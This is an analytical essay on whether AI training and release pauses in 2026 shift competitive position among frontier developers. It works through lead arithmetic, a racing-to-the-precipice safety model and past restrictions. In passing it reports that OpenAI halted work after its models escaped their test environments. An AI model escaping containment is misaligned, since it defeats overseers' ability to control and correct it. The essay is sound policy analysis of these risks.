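Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They were arguing for rules that would also bind their competitors, so they had a reason to emphasise it. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were close on most measures. In *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) gave their best models the same score, 174. He put annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion.

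These figures make it unlikely that the pauses badly damaged OpenAI, but they can't rule out a modest loss. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, and that use was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A strong new model and a shortage of computing power would both have changed its sales that autumn even without a pause. A training pause can even help a firm that is short of computing power, if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

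OpenAI may also have given up some access to investors' money. Huamani and Chan report that it decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, whereas Anthropic sold shares in November.

Anthropic has since slowed down too. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its current models stayed on sale. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend.

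Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress from the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages anyway. This is plausible, because *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the charts Kaplan published include three unreleased models, and that the one from November scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best model on sale. Anthropic therefore has a stronger model to finish and sell while it waits. But transferring 100 people still sets the company back, whatever stage its models have reached.

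Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day despite the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or welcomed the rules Amodei proposed for the whole industry. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

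### What a pause does to a lead

Measured in months of progress at normal speed, a developer's lead after a pause is

new lead = old lead + leader's progress − rival's progress.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead and the pause lasts three months.

| What happens during the three months | Lead afterwards | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone stops training and the rival keeps its speed | 3 months | 6 + 0 − 3 |
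| The leader alone stops training and the rival, which partly copies it, slows to half speed | 4.5 months | 6 + 0 − 1.5 |
| The leader keeps training but releases nothing | 6 months | 6 + 3 − 3 |
| Everyone stops training | 6 months | 6 + 0 − 0 |
| Everyone stops, but the rival copies a month's worth of published work | 5 months | 6 + 0 − 1 |
| Everyone agrees to stop, but the rival secretly continues | 3 months | 6 + 0 − 3 |
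| Everyone may train up to the leader's current level | 3 months | 6 + 0 − 3 |

A developer that stops only its releases keeps its technical lead but loses sales. Fable 5 made up about 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic in July. If a new model would bring in the same share of revenue, a firm earning $65 billion a year would forgo at most $1.3 billion by delaying it for three months. The loss would be smaller because many customers would buy the firm's older models instead. But the loss could be much larger if customers had been waiting for the new model or a rival released something better in the meantime.

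In the table's last row, the leader loses half its lead even though everyone obeys the rule, because the rival can keep training until it reaches the limit. After six months, the rival would catch up completely. Altman and Brockman's limits could have this effect if one developer reached them well before the others. If OpenAI and Anthropic are as close as Parekh's scores suggest, a limit would stop both at about the same time, and the developers behind them would gain.

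### Whether a pause hands the market to rivals

The objection that a pause gives the market to competitors holds only if rivals keep working, are close behind, win customers through their progress, and keep those customers. People who object on safety grounds add that the rivals who gain would be less careful.

Rivals would probably keep working if one developer paused alone. A joint pause is meant to prevent that, but developers would have to agree to it and trust each other to comply. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic has driven them to race. Huamani and Chan also cite foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026 without a formal agreement, but in different months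 and for different reasons.

The leading developers are close in capability. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half its lead in a six-week halt and all of it in three months. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would be long enough for an American rival to overtake it, and perhaps for a Chinese one to catch up.

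The link between a firm's progress and its customer numbers is weaker. A firm that stops only its training can keep selling its existing products, so it would lose customers later, if a rival released something better. Even then the loss might be modest and temporary, because the consumers Egan and colleagues followed responded only moderately to major releases, and the leader on OpenRouter has changed often.

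That may change if AI starts to do much of AI research. Suppose a rival gets three months ahead and its better models make its research 20% faster. In the next three months it makes 3.6 months of progress, which extends its lead by 0.6 months and improves its models further. A firm could then permanently lose its position because of a short pause. The past restrictions don't test this, because none stopped a leading developer's research for long.

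Amodei's plan includes a measure against this kind of runaway lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait reduces the advantage of being first if every developer observes it, but slows only Anthropic if no other developer does.

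The rivals who gain from a pause would not necessarily be less careful. If Anthropic lost its lead to a company with equally good safeguards, Anthropic's shareholders would suffer, but the public might be no less safe. Anthropic's concern about the "least cautious" developers is stronger when a pause doesn't cover all of them.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, agrees that China's position limits what the United States can do alone, but he reaches a different conclusion than Amodei. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing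 to China.

Both positions depend on how fast Chinese developers would move during an American pause. They might slow down if they had fewer American advances to learn from. Chip controls also hold some of them back, as Moonshot's warning about longer gaps between releases suggests. But a long pause would give China time to increase its chip production, and buyers who have been cut off have already been paying for local alternatives.

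### Whether a pause protects the leaders

Other critics fear that a pause would keep today's leaders in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf also asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

A pause that stops every developer where it stands preserves their order, but a limit on capability lets firms below it keep catching up. The 2023 letter proposed a limit of this kind, a halt to work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, which most developers had not yet matched.

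The leaders would have more money in either case, because they would keep selling their current models. At Parekh's figure of $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $20 billion during a three-month pause. It would still have large costs, but it would spend less on training. A start-up with no product would depend on its investors' money, and those investors might hesitate if they didn't know when it could train a competitive model.

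Leading developers could also gain from the conditions for resuming training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Research on the GDPR suggests that such fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, but the effect would probably be weaker here. For example, $20 million of documentation would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. A new developer may find the expertise harder to get than the money, especially if OpenAI and Anthropic already employ most of the people who can do this work.

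OpenAI says it wants to avoid this outcome. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues that safety requirements should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, and should not entrench incumbents. This would exempt most start-ups, but not one about to reach the frontier.

The evidence is therefore mixed. A short pause by all firms would leave them in about the same order, and a long enough limit would help followers catch up. A pause is more likely to entrench a few companies if it ends in permanent conditions that only they know how to meet.

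### Supporters who want time to catch up

Musk is the usual example of someone who might have wanted a pause for commercial reasons. He signed the 2023 letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. A six-month pause starting in late March would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-4 until late September, but it wouldn't have restricted xAI, which had no model near GPT-4's level.

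So the pause would have helped Musk whether or not that was why he supported it. It would also have helped every other developer below the limit, including those that opposed it. Many signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had no frontier company to promote. Musk's interests are a reason to be suspicious of his support, but we can't judge from them whether the proposal was sound.

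If Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf says, a wish to catch up can't explain Amodei's position. Critics instead suspect the leader of wanting to keep its lead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks in its headline whether the companies want "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". The two suspicions partly conflict, because a shared slowdown can't both narrow the leader's technical lead and preserve it. It could still benefit both sides if the follower closed the technical gap while the leader kept its customers.

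OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a shared slowdown in the autumn of 2026. It had already stopped work after its models escaped their test environments, so it would lose less ground if competitors slowed down too. Its safety concerns may also be sincere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

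### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure to cut safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

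A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can choose a safety level of at most

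s = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if that is larger.

For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.6. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the follower could have won with a safety level just below 0.5, for an expected payoff of just under 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by losing.

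If a pause halves the leader's lead to 0.15, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of a disaster rises from 40% to 70%. This supports the worry about pausing alone, provided that the leader gains nothing from the pause. If it uses the time to make its AI safer, the pause is itself a safety measure, and s already includes it.

The model also has a surprising result about information. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ and no team knows its own or anyone else's, each of n teams chooses

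s = μ ÷ (n × e), or 1 if that is larger.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. More teams make the race more dangerous, since five would choose a safety level of 0.2. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the average lead is one-third, so average safety is one-third and the chance of a disaster rises to 67%, because teams that know the race is close take more risks.

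OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards sharing this information when they published their loss curves. The model predicts that, without an agreement, knowing they are nearly level would encourage both to take risks. But developers must share such measurements to check compliance with a common limit, so publishing them is more useful if the developers also agree on a limit.

The model's biggest weakness for predicting market position is its assumption that only one team wins. Today's AI companies share the market, and customers move between them. A developer that comes second by a few months can still earn billions, so it has less reason to take extreme risks than a team in the model. The model fits better if the first company to automate AI research could leave everyone else behind.

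### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a developer restricts access to a dangerous AI model it already has. The analysis is therefore relevant to a pause on release, not on training. It compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, with the defenders of computer systems. Both look for a substitute, for example by developing one, stealing one or using a foreign release.

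Each group finds a substitute at a random time, and its chance of finding one soon is always the same however long it has been looking. If it succeeds at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it has a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A group with several independent routes adds up their rates. In Commey's baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders have a rate of 0.70, or about 1.43 years.

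| Length of restriction | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 5% | 4% |
| 3 months | 21% | 16% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% |

Counting later time for less, Commey proves that restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. In that case, releasing a model that is equally useful to both adds more to defenders' expected ability, because more defenders than adversaries would otherwise still be without the capability. This doesn't imply that developers should release dangerous models, because a release also helps opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

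The full model compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted open weights, and each is best under some assumptions. One policy gives selected defenders access before the public release. They get a real head start only if they put protections in place before that release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take three months on average and the public release comes after three months, their chance of succeeding is 57% under the baseline figures.

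The same reasoning can apply to firms' market shares, which Commey doesn't study. When a leading developer withholds a model, a well-funded rival can probably match it sooner than a start-up can, so the rival gains relative to the start-up. A large company that already pays several AI providers can replace a missing model faster than a small company can. The table suggests that these differences would be small after 19 days and much larger after a year.

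An agreement among developers to pause would violate Commey's assumption that each group's search is independent of the other's, because it would remove several routes for everyone at once. Substitutes would arrive more slowly, since competitors would not be releasing new models that could be used instead.

### The closest real cases

Every kind of pause resembles some past restriction, but the differences are often as important as the similarities.

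| Kind of pause | Nearest real case | What happened | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm stops offering its newest model | Fable 5, June 2026 | Many users fell back on older Claude models, and rivals' measured gains were small | The model had been on sale for only three days |
| One country stops use of one firm's models | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Some users got round the block | There were few other chatbots to switch to |
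| One firm stops some training | OpenAI, August and September 2026; Anthropic's delay | No sign of a large loss for OpenAI; Anthropic's delay is too recent to judge | The stops were short or partial, so they used up little of a lead |
| All firms must meet new conditions | GDPR | Fewer new apps appeared, and Google gained share among websites' suppliers | The law was permanent, and a single person can build an app |
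| American firms stop and foreign firms continue | Chip controls on China | Chinese chipmakers grew | The controls took away supplies; a pause would leave current models on sale |
| All leading firms delay releases | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 26 to 30 June 2026 | Customers used older models from both firms | It lasted five days, covered two firms and didn't stop their research |
| Firms agree on a limit to ability | US performance limits on chips for China | Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with the limits | Chip performance is easier to measure than AI ability |
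| All frontier developers stop training | None | – | – |

The chip limits are the most useful precedent for Kaplan's warning about gaming a measure. Nvidia designed the H800 to meet the first limits, and it was still good enough to train DeepSeek's models. AI developers would have the same incentive to build the best model they could just inside a limit, and regulators would find this harder to detect than with chips.

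### Designing a pause to limit shifts in market position

If a pause starts on the same date for every developer, none gains because its rivals stopped first, but the pause can still affect them unequally. Suppose developer A finishes training a model on 31 March and developer B plans to train one from April to July. A three-month pause from 1 April leaves A with a new model to sell and delays B's until October. Letting each developer finish its run before pausing would be fairer to B, but it would allow another powerful model to appear. Announcing the date far in advance would encourage developers to train as much as possible before it.

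Publishing the conditions for ending a restriction helps customers and investors plan, as ChatGPT's users in Italy could once the regulator set out its terms. It also leaves officials less room to favour particular companies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the June order as improvised and reports suspicion that senior officials were choosing favourites for personal and political reasons.

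The conditions also have to specify whether developers resume separately or together. If each may resume when it meets the conditions, the first to do so gains a lead, which rewards good safety work but also favours firms with more staff. If everyone has to wait for the slowest, no one gains this lead, but a developer that is behind could delay on purpose while it catches up by other means. A fixed end date avoids both problems, but the pause could end before anyone has solved the safety problem that led to it.

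If a pause left out foreign developers and lasted long enough, they would gain customers and technical leads. Lehane accepts that safety standards will eventually have to extend across borders, and that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. An agreement could cover new open-weight models but not the copies people already have, which they could keep adapting. Lehane thinks most open models compete on cost, control and response speed, so they might mainly take customers who don't need the best model.

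A pause that defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them might also accidentally leave out developers of some of the strongest models. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A developer with efficient methods could stay under a limit set at that level while a less efficient competitor had to stop.

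Continued access to older models during a pause would do the most to keep customers with their current providers, as switching to other models from the same firm did during the Fable 5 suspension. It would also favour firms that already have good models to sell, so it would limit rivals' gains but make it harder for new firms to enter the market.

If a pause restricts release but not internal use, a firm could also use its best unreleased model to speed up its own research and come out of the pause further ahead. Kaplan suggests combining his measures with the waiting period Amodei has proposed for research use. Outsiders would need some way to check what a company does with a model that only its own staff can use.
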